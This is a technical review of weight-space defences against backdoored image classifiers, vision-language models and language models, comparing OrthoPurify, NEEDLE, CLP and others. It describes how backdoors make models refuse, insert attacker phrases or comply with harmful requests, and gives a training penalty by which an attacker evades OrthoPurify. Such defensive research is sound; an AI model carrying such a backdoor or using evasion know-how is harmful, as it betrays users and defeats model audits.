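Neuron weight change measures how far a neuron's weights move but ignores the direction. OrthoPurify, a method for models that caption pictures and answer questions about them, uses the direction. It compares the main directions of a suspect model's weight update with those of a clean update and removes those the clean update lacks. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero in all its main tests. On an ordinary image classifier, however, a similar projection usually left the backdoor working, even though the researcher had the trigger.

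### Two updates and the angles between them

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* is about models with three parts. An encoder turns a picture into features, an adapter converts the features into input for the language model, and the language model generates the answer. Developers often train only the adapter for a new task. In the main experiments, the attacker trains the adapter on 3,000 examples, usually with a trigger in 10% of them, so that pictures with the trigger produce the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

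The defender has the suspect adapter $W_{\text{bd}}$, a few clean examples and the public adapter weights $W_{\text{pre}}$ from before the training, which serve as a reference checkpoint. Subtracting one from the other gives the update

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{bd}}-W_{\text{pre}}.$$

This removes the starting weights, which can hide a weak backdoor. A truncated SVD of $\Delta W$ gives its $k$ strongest input directions, the columns of $V_{\text{bd}}$. The same calculation for a clean update gives $V_{\text{cl}}$.

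Principal angles describe how far two subspaces differ. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle belongs to the closest remaining pair of directions at right angles to the pairs already found. All $k$ angles come from one more SVD:

$$V_{\text{bd}}^{\top}V_{\text{cl}}=P\,\mathrm{diag}(\cos\theta_1,\dots,\cos\theta_k)\,Q^{\top}.$$

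The angle is 0° when both subspaces contain the direction and 90° when the direction is orthogonal to the clean subspace. As with a single row, the sine of the angle gives the residual, so a direction of length 1 at 70° leaves a residual of length 0.94 after projection onto the clean subspace.

Suppose the training of the "bird" model changed a layer of four neurons and three inputs by

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&0.4\\4&0&-0.3\\0&1&0\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix},$$

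where the third input responds only to the white patch. The singular values are 5, 2.06 and 1, and their directions are the first, third and second inputs. With $k=2$, the suspect subspace contains the first input and the patch input. If the main directions of the clean update are the first and second inputs, the principal angles are 0° and 90°, and the angle of 90° belongs to the patch input.

The OrthoPurify team first made this comparison with a genuine clean update of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model. With $k=5$, most angles were below 30° for each of six attacks, but one exceeded 70°. The backdoored and clean updates had almost the same singular values, so the strength of the directions would not have revealed the backdoor. The team calls this "direction hijacking" because the backdoor seems to take over a few directions that clean training would have used for the task.

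### A clean update without a clean model

A defender normally has no clean model, so OrthoPurify makes a substitute by briefly training the public weights on clean examples. The standard setting uses 64 examples and eight steps. With plain gradient descent, the update is a scaled sum of clean gradients. After a single step, its main input directions therefore span the clean-gradient subspace, computed at the public weights rather than the suspect ones.

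This choice avoids two weaknesses of gradients from a finished model. The public adapter has not yet learned the new task, so its errors are not close to zero, and a few difficult pictures are less likely to dominate the gradient. The encoder is frozen, so the features entering the first adapter layer also stay the same throughout training.

A few pictures are enough because each contributes many feature vectors. LLaVA divides a picture into 576 patches, so eight pictures supply 4,608 vectors. With eight examples, OrthoPurify still reduced the ASR to zero for all four attacks tested with different amounts of data.

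The brief training needs to find the right directions, but it does not need to move the weights far along them. The team supports this with a bound on the angle $\Theta$ between the measured and true subspaces:

$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}}.$$

$E$ is the error in the average gradient, and the denominator is the gap between the last singular value inside the subspace and the first one outside it. If the gradients are independent samples taken at nearly constant weights, the error after $T$ steps is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$.

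Going from one step to two therefore reduces the error by only 29%, so the bound cannot by itself explain why a few steps are enough. Either the gradients must already have been consistent or the gap must have been large. The measurements are more convincing. After two steps with eight pictures each, the directions OrthoPurify selected had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those selected using the genuine clean model.

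### Selecting and removing directions

OrthoPurify selects every direction with a principal angle above 50°. Let $I$ be the set of their positions. The matrix

$$D=V_{\text{bd}}P_{:,I}$$

has the selected input directions as its columns, and the repaired weights are

$$W_{\text{pur}}=W_{\text{bd}}-\Delta W\,DD^{\top}.$$

In the example, this sets the third column of $\Delta W$ to zero. It removes only what the suspect training added along these directions and keeps any weight the public adapter already had there. The earlier five-step procedure would measure everything outside the clean subspace, but OrthoPurify examines only the $k$ strongest directions of the suspect update, so it leaves weaker ones in place.

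A control experiment tested whether it mattered which directions were removed. For the BadNets attack, OrthoPurify selected three of the ten strongest directions, which accounted for 3.4% of the update's squared size. Removing them reduced the ASR from 99.4% to zero. Removing three of the ten at random left an average ASR of 70.7%, and results varied widely between draws. Removing the three most closely aligned with the clean update left an ASR of 83.8% and lowered caption quality.

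Removing the most closely aligned directions also reduced the ASR to zero for two other attacks, WaNet and ISSBA. These backdoors depended on directions that clean training also uses, so a zero ASR does not prove that the removed directions belong only to the backdoor. Keeping only the selected directions of the update gave a low ASR, which again suggests that the backdoors rely on directions that clean training uses.

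Clean models also have directions with large angles, and OrthoPurify selected some in all four clean models the team tested it on. This is expected because unrelated directions in a large space are almost always nearly at right angles. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, a random direction typically forms an angle of about 84° with a ten-dimensional subspace. A direction that arose by accident in training can therefore exceed the cut-off angle if it is strong enough to be among the top $k$. A large angle means that the stand-in update lacks that direction, and the reason may be harmless. OrthoPurify is therefore a repair method and cannot determine whether a model has a backdoor.

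### From a direction back to neurons

The columns of $D$ are directions in input space. They show which patterns in the input the suspect training taught the layer to use, but not which neurons use them. Multiplying the update by $D$ recovers the neurons. For row $i$, the statistic

$$q_i=\big\|(\Delta W\,D)_i\big\|$$

measures how much of the neuron's weight change lies along the selected directions. The squares of all the $q_i$ add up to the squared size of what OrthoPurify removes, so each row's share is easy to calculate.

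In the example, the four rows have values of 0.4, 0.3, 0 and 2. The fourth neuron accounts for 94% of the removed weight, even though it changed less in total than the first or second neuron. A row outlier score based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) could then rank the neurons in a larger layer.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* does not take this extra step, so there is no measurement of how well $q_i$ agrees with the trigger-activated change (TAC). High values might not be concentrated in a few neurons, because OrthoPurify removes a direction just as easily when it is spread thinly across thousands of rows.

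### Results across triggers, models and defences

The main tests covered captioning and question answering on two models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Four of the six attacks were BadNets, a blended picture, WaNet, and ISSBA, which hides a different pattern in each picture. The other two, TrojVLM and VLOOD, use a patch and insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer. The table gives the ASR averaged over the six attacks, calculated from the individual results.

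| Defence | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, questions | Qwen, captions | Qwen, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 82.6% | 95.6% | 51.2% | 16.9% |
| Fine-Pruning | 26.9% | 47.2% | 43.7% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 53.4% | 53.2% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Pruning by row length | 32.0% | 49.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

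Each result comes from 512 test images, so an observed ASR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

The team adapted pruning by row length from the method of Zheng and colleagues, with a cut-off of one standard deviation above the layer's mean. This pruning failed on Qwen, which shows that a simple row outlier score can miss a backdoor that comparing directions removes. But OrthoPurify had an important advantage because it used the public adapter, while the pruning methods used only the suspect weights. The team also had to adapt the pruning methods from image classifiers.

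For comparison, the team fine-tuned the suspect adapter on 1,000 clean examples. They did not test discarding it and using the same examples to train a new adapter on the public weights, which would have no backdoor to remove. OrthoPurify is most useful when the defender has too few examples to train a new adapter. It took 46 seconds on one graphics card and preserved most of what the suspect adapter had learned from the attacker's 3,000 examples.

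Clean performance usually changed little. On LLaVA, the average caption score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, rose from 120.8 to 126.8. The team suggests that removing the directions often restores quality lost to the backdoor. But a clean LLaVA model's score also rose, from 125.2 to 133.1, so the gain may have another cause. The largest loss was in question answering, where the LLaVA model with the VLOOD backdoor fell from 70.2 to 61.4.

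The repair was less precise when the team took the stand-in's clean examples from another photo collection. The ASR of BadNets was still zero, but LLaVA's caption score fell from 121.5 to 111.8. OrthoPurify also worked when the attacker had trained all 7 billion of the model's weights. When only the image encoder carried the backdoor, OrthoPurify reduced the ASR from 96.9% to 6.8%, while the false-alarm rate in a clean model was 2.7%.

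An attacker who knows about OrthoPurify can train against it by adding the penalty

$$\lambda\,\big\|\Delta W(I-V_{\text{cl}}V_{\text{cl}}^{\top})\big\|_F^2$$

to the training loss, where $I$ is the identity matrix and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. The matrix inside the norm contains the residuals of the update's rows, so the penalty reduces exactly what a residual-based detector would measure. With moderate values of $\lambda$, the BadNets backdoor kept an ASR above 91% after repair at the usual cut-off of 50°. Lowering the cut-off to 20° brought the ASR back to zero, and a stronger penalty destroyed the backdoor during training. However, a defender without the trigger would not see that the usual cut-off had failed. The team's advice is to lower it as far as clean performance allows.

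### Removing and re-inserting the strongest components

OrthoPurify assumes that a backdoor depends on a few directions. *ProjLens* tests this more directly, also on LLaVA's two-layer adapter. The paper's four backdoors make the model refuse to answer, add a malicious sentence, describe a picture that is not there, or comply with harmful requests.

The adapter's update as a whole was not low-rank. In its SVD, the strongest component accounted for about 20% of the total in three attacks and less than half in the fourth. The low-rank claim applies only to the part of the update that the backdoor needs, and the team tested it by removing the strongest components from the backdoored weights. The scores below measure task performance, not ASR. They presumably come from triggered pictures, since the refusal model reached 66.7% on clean ones.

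| Backdoor and measure | Before removal | Strongest component removed, layer 1 | Strongest component removed, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (accuracy) | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% |
| Compliance with harmful requests (harmless answers) | 28.9% (layer 1), 29.9% (layer 2) | 86.9% | 37.9% |
| False description (caption score) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Added sentence (caption score) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

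Removing a single component made a large difference to the first two backdoors, although the effective layer differed between them. The false-description model recovered only partly, with a caption score of 0.95 on clean pictures. Removal did not help with the added sentence, and removing five components from the second layer lowered the score further, to 0.31.

Removing every component would always remove the backdoor, because it would restore the adapter as it was before the attack, but it would also erase the useful training. The number of components that must be removed therefore matters. It was small for some of the backdoors, but the added sentence shows that this is not a general rule.

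Restoring the backdoor by putting components back into the clean adapter was harder. In the refusal model, re-inserting only the strongest component produced an ASR of 0%. Re-inserting the three strongest components in both layers produced 75.4%, compared with 91.8% for the complete backdoor. A component can therefore be necessary for a backdoor but not sufficient, which agrees with what OrthoPurify found when keeping only the selected directions.

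ProjLens removes the strongest components of the update, whether or not clean training would have produced them. OrthoPurify removes components at large angles to the directions of clean updates, regardless of their strength. These accounted for only 3% to 15% of the update's squared size in the control experiment. If the backdoor and the clean task share the strongest component, removing it harms both. This may explain some of the uneven results, although the attacks also differed in their triggers and targets.

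A low-rank change can still involve many neurons. For the refusal backdoor, ProjLens compared how strongly and how often the adapter's neurons fired on clean and triggered pictures. The two distributions were nearly identical, and ProjLens concluded that no neurons were dedicated to the trigger. This test cannot rule out a small group of such neurons, because ten unusual neurons would barely change the distribution in a layer of thousands. Neurons could also exchange roles without changing it at all. TAC would be a better test because it compares each neuron's activation on triggered pictures with the same neuron's activation on clean ones.

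The team also examined how the attack changed the adapter's output. The output shifted in nearly the same direction for clean and triggered pictures. In the backdoor designed to produce a refusal, that direction pointed towards the refusal's first words. The size of the shift for each part of a picture correlated with the strength of its incoming features at above 0.95. The team hypothesizes that the trigger changes these strengths and so pushes the output far enough to activate the backdoor. If so, clean pictures also use the backdoor's output direction, but with less effect, and a search for a separate direction would be more likely to succeed on the input side, which OrthoPurify examines.

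### When projection fails despite a known trigger

In *InstantForget*, Yu (2026) tested projection with better information than any normal defender would have, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned data. For each of four attacks, Yu ran 5,000 training images through the network with and without the trigger, recorded the features just before the final layer, and calculated the differences. The columns of $U$ are the strongest singular directions of these differences and describe how the trigger shifts the features.

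The edit replaces the features $h$ with

$$h'=(I-\alpha UU^{\top})h,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal. Yu tried nine ranks between 1 and 256 and six strengths, and selected the setting with the lowest sum of ASR and lost clean accuracy. For every attack, this was full removal of one direction. The results are averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | ASR after projection | Remaining margin | Predictions moved off the target |
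|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 13.9% | −0.67 | 85.8% |
| WaNet (warping) | 68.3% | 0.11 | 32.5% |
| Blended (pattern over the whole picture) | 88.8% | 0.44 | 11.8% |
| SIG (wave pattern) | 94.1% | 0.75 | 6.0% |

The projection failed even though it removed the relevant direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.97 with the final layer's row for the target class. Knowing how many directions the trigger used did not help either. A measure of this spread had a correlation of 0.98 with the difficulty of removal in one set of runs, but only 0.28 over all twelve runs.

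Yu's explanation concerns the scores that the final layer gives to the classes. Let $m$ be the lead of the target class over its strongest rival for a triggered picture. Removing a direction lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the highest rival score by $\delta_o$. The prediction changes if

$$m-(\delta_t+\delta_o)<0.$$

Suppose a patched image of a car scores 12 for "bird" and 2 for "car", the second-highest class. If the projection lowers the "bird" score by 6 and raises the "car" score by 3, "bird" still leads by 1 and the attack succeeds.

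Across the twelve runs, the quantity on the left had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of predictions that changed. A strong correlation is expected, because the quantity is the target's lead after the projection, and a prediction changes exactly when that lead becomes negative. The formula accounts for the failures but doesn't explain why some triggers produce such large leads. Part of the reason may be that projecting out even a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the target row leaves 28% of the row's length. The remainder can still favour "bird", especially if the trigger has suppressed the features of a car.

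More sophisticated ways to erase a direction did no better. LEACE, which makes the smallest change that linearly removes a concept from the features, left an average ASR of 99.2%. Yu therefore abandoned projection for a method that flags pictures with unusual features and replaces those features with an average of the other classes. This lowered the average ASR to 7.1% but reduced clean accuracy from 95.4% to 89.2%, and it failed against an attacker who trained the backdoor to resist it. The method detects suspicious inputs and does not identify backdoored neurons.

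### Can the two results be compared?

OrthoPurify removed patch, blended and warped triggers completely, while Yu's projection succeeded mainly on the patch. Both methods project the rows of a weight matrix, because multiplying the features by $(I-\alpha UU^{\top})$, as Yu does, has the same effect as multiplying the final layer's weight matrix by it. But Yu's edit removes all the weight along the chosen direction, including what clean training put there, while OrthoPurify removes only the change since the reference checkpoint. Yu had no such checkpoint for the poisoned classifiers.

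The location of the edit also matters because the trigger is more likely to overlap with clean features in late layers. Yu found average principal angles of only 3° to 8° between the trigger's directions and those of the target class just before the final layer. If the clean-gradient subspace contains the target-class directions, a cut-off of 50° would select none of the trigger's directions, and OrthoPurify would leave the backdoor in place. The backdoor may be easier to separate in the adapter, which comes earlier, because the phrase "you have been hacked lol" is never the right output for a clean picture.

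The OrthoPurify paper reports one classification test, on a larger model fine-tuned to recognise the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The ASR fell from 95.3% to zero and clean accuracy remained at about 71%. However, the attack was BadNets, which Yu's projection could also largely remove. The comparison still lacks a test of OrthoPurify on a classifier with a blended, warped or wave-pattern trigger. Without one, the success on vision-language models is weak evidence of how OrthoPurify would perform on the "bird" classifier.

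### Protecting refusals while removing a backdoor

In language models, the overlap can involve behaviour the defender wants to keep, such as the refusals in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*. The study covers six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion weights, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. At each layer, the team took the difference in average activation between triggered and ordinary prompts, removed the part parallel to the ordinary average, and scaled the result to a direction $b$ of length 1.

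Plain removal changes a layer's output weights so that the layer can no longer write anything along $b$:

$$W'=W-b\,b^{\top}W.$$

The team measured the side effect in Gemma with a backdoor that makes the model answer triggered prompts with an insult. Plain removal left an ASR of 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14 percentage points.

The remedy, called NEEDLE, first collects refusals and compliant answers to harmful prompts. From the differences in activation, it derives four directions at right angles to each other, the columns of $R$, which represent refusal. It then takes the part of the backdoor direction outside this subspace,

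$$u=(I-RR^{\top})\,b,$$

and changes the weights to

$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}.$$

The new weights write nothing along $b$, because $b^{\top}u=\|u\|^2$, and they write the same as before along the four refusal directions, because $R^{\top}u=0$. NEEDLE edits the layers in order, from the 12th to the 34th in Gemma. It makes a small correction after each edit, since changes in earlier layers alter the inputs of later ones.

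In the same test, NEEDLE reduced the ASR to 3% and limited the rise in harmful answers to 5.8 points. With only one refusal direction protected, the rise was 11.6 points, so most of the benefit came from protecting several. The average ASR over the six backdoors fell from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1% on average.

The backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, and in Qwen they kept an ASR of up to 15.5%. The formula shows why this is difficult. If most of $b$ lies inside the refusal subspace, $u$ is short, and dividing by its squared length makes the change to the weights large. When $u$ has a length of 0.5, the change is twice as large as in plain removal. If $b$ lies entirely inside the subspace, no edit can satisfy both conditions unless the layer already writes nothing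 along $b$.

NEEDLE edits the output side of a matrix, so it is easy to see which rows it changes. Each row $i$ changes by a multiple of the same vector $b^{\top}W$, and the multiple is proportional to the entry $u_i$. The size of $u_i$ therefore shows how much the repair changes row $i$, but a row that contributes strongly to the backdoor can still have a low value because NEEDLE deliberately protects refusals.

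NEEDLE also assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how to insert it into a prompt, because calculating $b$ requires triggered examples. A defender with that knowledge could compute TAC directly and would not need clean gradients to guess which neurons carry the backdoor.

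## Singular-value scores without clean gradients

OrthoPurify requires clean examples and a trusted copy of the model, and NEEDLE requires the trigger. A defender who has only the finished weights can still look for neurons or directions that are unusually strong. Two methods, from 2022 and 2024, use singular values to find them. Clean gradients are worth computing only if they improve on these methods' results, either by finding backdoored neurons that the weights alone would miss or by flagging fewer harmless ones.

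### How far a channel can move

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), the method of Zheng and colleagues, starts from the fact that a small trigger can completely change a network's answer. They argue that some channels, meaning the outputs of individual filters, must be very sensitive to small changes in the picture. The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For channel $i$ it is the smallest number $L_i$ that satisfies

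$$\|F_i(x)-F_i(x')\|_2\le L_i\,\|x-x'\|_2\quad\text{for all pictures }x,x'.$$

If $L_i=4$, changing the picture by a distance of 0.5 moves the channel's output by at most 2.

The exact constant of a deep network is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy. A layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most its largest singular value $\sigma(W)$, and ReLU never increases a difference. A channel in layer $l$ therefore satisfies

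$$L_i\le\sigma\big(w_i^{(l)}\big)\prod_{j=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(j)}\big).$$

All channels in a layer share the product over the earlier layers, so it drops out when CLP compares them, leaving only $\sigma(w_i)$. In a fully connected layer, $\sigma(w_i)$ is the length of the row, because a single row has only one singular value.

CLP scores a convolutional filter by the largest singular value of its matrix of channels by positions. This score is an approximation, not a strict bound, because an exact calculation would need a much larger matrix describing the filter's effect on the whole image. For a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time, the exact value is between one and three times the approximation. It is at the lower end when all the weights are at one position and close to the upper end when the weights are equal at all nine positions, so two filters with the same score can differ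 almost threefold in their true sensitivity.

### The first tests of channel pruning

To test whether the score tracks the backdoor, Zheng and colleagues plotted it against the trigger-activated change (TAC) for every layer of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets backdoor. In some layers, a few channels had an extremely high TAC, and most of these also had an unusually high score. The researchers call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and the plot covers only one attack.

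CLP prunes every channel with a z-score above $u$ within its layer. Zheng and colleagues used $u=3$ for CIFAR-10 and $u=5$ for Tiny ImageNet, although the best value varied between architectures. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 98.7% to 2.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. Over seven attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the average ASR fell from 97.5% to 1.9%, while clean accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.4%. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove, with an ASR of about 9% to 10% after pruning. The procedure took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

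On CIFAR-10, CLP also did better than methods that used 500 clean images, but this comparison is less convincing. Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 18.2%, mostly because it failed against one version of BadNets. For three of the seven attacks, the paper prints exactly the same accuracy and ASR for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation, which looks like a copying error.

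Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning and Two-Stage Backdoor Defense both became less effective when the attacker poisoned less of the training data. CLP was more stable. Zheng and colleagues varied the poisoned share between 1% and 10% for five attacks, and the ASR after pruning never rose above about 10%. The highest ASR came from the clean-label attack. They attribute it to 1% poisoning in the text but list it under 10% in the table, so the table's labels are probably reversed. They did not test shares below 1%.

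### Scoring components of a layer

A backdoor may spread across many filters, none of which is an outlier. Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Clean & Compact*, therefore score the components of a decomposition instead of the filters. They start with the Tucker-2 decomposition, which performs two SVDs for each convolutional layer. One uses the familiar matrix with a row for each filter, and the other uses a matrix with a row for each input channel. The decomposition then writes the layer as a core block of numbers, $\mathcal G$, combined with the singular directions from both matrices:

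$$\mathcal W=\mathcal G\times_1U_1\times_2U_2.$$

$U_1$ holds the patterns across filters and $U_2$ the patterns across input channels. The symbols $\times_1$ and $\times_2$ mean multiplication along the first and second dimensions of the core.

Clean & Compact pools the singular values from the two matrices and turns each one into a z-score $z_j$. If $z_j$ exceeds a cut-off $\tau$, the method multiplies the component by $\tau/z_j$. At the default $\tau=4$, a component with a score of 8 loses half its strength, and one with a score of 3 does not change. (The printed formula also multiplies by the standard deviation of the pooled values. The version here follows the accompanying description.)

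Phan and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-18 with a WaNet backdoor. As they lowered $\tau$, the last convolutional layer responded less and less to triggered images, while its response to clean images hardly changed. The strongest components of this network therefore mattered more for the backdoor than for the clean task.

Shrinking them still costs some accuracy, so the method fine-tunes the network on artificial pictures. It generates 5,120 of these by adjusting random images until their statistics in each layer match those stored by batch normalisation. It then looks for small perturbations $\delta$ that make the repaired network misclassify the pictures. In the WaNet example, most of the perturbed pictures ended up in the attacker's class, so they can stand in for triggered ones. Fine-tuning minimises

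$$\|f_{\text{bd}}(x)-f(x)\|_2^2-\gamma\,\|f_{\text{bd}}(x+\delta)-f(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

This step trains the repaired network $f$ to match the outputs of the backdoored network $f_{\text{bd}}$ on the artificial pictures and to differ from them on the perturbed ones. It changes only the batch normalisation layers.

Phan and colleagues tested the two stages separately on four CIFAR-10 attacks, with these average results:

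| Repair | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| Shrinking strong components | 90.3% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning on artificial pictures | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| Both | 91.9% | 2.5% |

Shrinking the components accounts for most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR), but the results varied between attacks. Shrinking alone left an ASR of 14.3% for BadNets and 1.5% for the input-aware attack.

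Clean & Compact can also discard weak components to make the network smaller. With a quarter of the original parameters, the repaired networks had an ASR below 5% in all eight CIFAR-10 tests and a clean accuracy between 89% and 93%.

An attacker who knows the method can shrink the strong components at the end of every training pass, so that the backdoor depends on them less. The complete method still reduced the ASR to between 1.6% and 3.8% against four such attacks. Phan and colleagues do not report the stages separately for these models, so the fine-tuning may have been responsible for the reduction.

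It's easy to find the filters that use a component, even though a component is not a neuron. When the decomposed matrix has one row per filter, component $j$ contributes a vector of length $\sigma_j|u_{ij}|$ to filter $i$, where $u_{ij}$ is the filter's entry in the $j$-th left singular vector. Phan and colleagues did not calculate this score because shrinking a component does not require knowing which filters use it.

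### How channel pruning fared later

Phan and colleagues also ran CLP on their own models. The table averages their results over six attacks on CIFAR-10 and four on each of the other two datasets. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 93.7% | 98.4% | 70.0% |
| Clean accuracy, CLP | 89.3% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
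| Clean accuracy, Clean & Compact | 91.8% | 97.9% | 67.1% |
| ASR, no defence | 99.4% | 97.1% | 79.3% |
| ASR, CLP | 2.3% | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| ASR, Clean & Compact | 2.2% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

CLP again removed most of the backdoors, but it reduced accuracy much more than in the original tests. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.7 originally, and by almost 19 points on CIFAR-100. The number of classes alone does not explain this, because Zheng and colleagues lost only one point on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They raised $u$ to 5 for that dataset, and Phan and colleagues do not state which value they used. A cut-off that was too low for CIFAR-100 would explain the loss there.

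CLP can prune a network without data, but a defender would need clean, labelled images to notice such a loss.

The rule did worse on vision-language models. In 2026, OrthoPurify adapted it to prune by row length. This version lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA but had almost no effect on Qwen.

### What clean gradients could add

The Lipschitz constant bounds the gradient of a channel's output with respect to the input image over all possible images, including unrealistic ones. The gradients in the earlier sections are taken with respect to the weights and computed on real clean images, so they can show whether the clean task uses a large weight, which the weight's size cannot show.

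To illustrate the difference, suppose the six-row layer from the earlier example gains a seventh, harmless row with weights $(9,8,0,0.5)$. The table gives each row's score based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), calculated first from row lengths and then from residuals with $k=2$.

| Row | Length | Score from length | Residual | Score from residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, $(2,1,3,0)$ | 3.7 | −2.2 | 3.0 | 16.9 |
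| Harmless, $(9,8,0,0.5)$ | 12.1 | 12.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Pruning neurons with long rows would remove the harmless neuron and keep the backdoored one. The residual correctly identifies the backdoored neuron because the clean gradients account for the large weights 9 and 8.

This example is artificial, and experiments with CLP suggest that backdoored filters in convolutional networks often do have large weights. The ablation by Hashemifar and colleagues also supports this, since the largest singular value alone accounted for most of the drop in ASR. In such networks, gradients may matter more for sparing useful filters than for finding strong backdoored ones.

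Clean gradients could also refine Clean & Compact. A defender with some clean images could measure how much of each strong component's input direction lies inside the clean-gradient subspace, then shrink only the components whose directions lie mostly outside it. This would resemble OrthoPurify but would not need a trusted copy. Phan and colleagues assumed a defender with no data, so they did not test this.

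### Class directions in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the final layer uses it to predict the image's class.

Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, point out that channel scores such as CLP's suit convolutional networks but do not transfer directly to vision transformers. A single coordinate of the residual stream is not a natural unit to score, because a feature can combine many coordinates and a large model can have more features than coordinates.

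They examined public models with 12 layers, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They used the trigger to calculate a backdoor direction from the average difference in activations between triggered and clean images. They then removed this direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream, using the same formula as the plain removal in the NEEDLE study. Over 33 models, this lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The one exception was the blended attack on CIFAR-100, where the model with 5% poisoning still had an ASR of 53.9%. Yu's projection, which also used the trigger, had mostly failed on a ResNet-18, but it edited only the features just before the final layer, whereas this edit reaches every layer.

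Removing the direction requires the trigger, so Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a test that uses only the weights. Let $c_i$ be the final layer's row for class $i$, and $W^{(l)}$ a matrix through which layer $l$ writes to the residual stream. In an ordinary classifier, one would not expect early layers to write directly towards a particular class. A backdoor could create such a shortcut. The test calculates the products $a_{ij}^{(l)}=(c_i^{\top}W^{(l)})_j$ for the first $n$ layers and adds up the large ones:

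$$s_i=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\ \sum_{j:\,|a_{ij}^{(l)}|>t}\big|a_{ij}^{(l)}\big|.$$

(The printed formula counts the products above $t$, but the text describes adding up their values, as here.) The test then compares the highest class score with the second highest:

$$Z=\frac{s_{\text{top}}-s_{\text{second}}}{\max(\mathrm{sd},\,t)}.$$

Here sd is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. A $Z$ above 3 marks the model as backdoored and the top class as the likely target. If "bird" has a score of 4, the next-highest class has a score of 1, and the standard deviation is 0.5, then $Z=6$, provided that $t$ is below 0.5.

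The products $a_{ij}$ are a simple kind of gradient. If one ignores the effect of later layers, $a_{ij}$ is the rate at which the score of class $i$ rises as input $j$ of the matrix increases, and the defender can compute it without any images. In the feed-forward part of a layer, each input comes from one hidden neuron, so the largest products for a flagged class also point to candidate neurons. Karayalçin and colleagues use only the class totals and do not check these candidates against TAC.

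The test worked well for WaNet and BPP, was often borderline for SSBA, and did not work at all for patch triggers such as TrojanNN.

Karayalçin and colleagues attribute this to which layers detect the trigger. WaNet, BPP and SSBA change the whole image slightly, so the network can detect the change in each patch separately and pass the result to the class token in relatively early layers. A trigger that is a small square or a fixed picture requires detectors that depend on position, and its signal reaches the class token later, so the early weights contain no clear shortcut.

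The results also depend on $n$ and $t$. Many combinations gave a high value for the correct class for WaNet, but far fewer did for SSBA. A defender has to choose a combination without knowing the attack. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the training could avoid the shortcut fairly easily. But the test needs no data and takes about a minute per model.

### Applying SVD to triggered activations

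*Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines* assumes the defender already has examples of the trigger, which the team calls a "near-oracle" assumption. The defender doesn't need to know which trigger each example contains, but the examples must come from the attack they are defending against.

The method first records the average activation $\mu_i$ of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on clean pictures. For every triggered picture $x_j$, it then calculates the difference

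$$\Delta_{ij}=A_i(x_j)-\mu_i.$$

It stacks these differences in a matrix with one row per picture and applies SVD. The entries of the first right singular vector, $v_1$, serve as suspicion scores for the neurons. The defence itself uses the first 18 directions, $V_{18}$, and weakens them whenever the network processes a picture:

$$h'=h-0.78\,V_{18}V_{18}^{\top}h.$$

The suspicion scores may capture only part of the backdoor. In a validation test, $v_1$ accounted for 10.7% of the sum of squared singular values. Removing it alone left an ASR of about 50%, while removing 18 directions left 1.15%. One reason may be that the method subtracts the clean average instead of the same picture's activation without the trigger. The matrix therefore also contains ordinary variation between pictures.

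A defender with these examples can score neurons more simply by averaging $\Delta_{ij}$ over the pictures. This gives approximately the signed version of TAC, as long as the triggered and clean pictures show similar subjects. The SVD is useful for finding further directions to weaken, but a basic ranking of the neurons does not require it.

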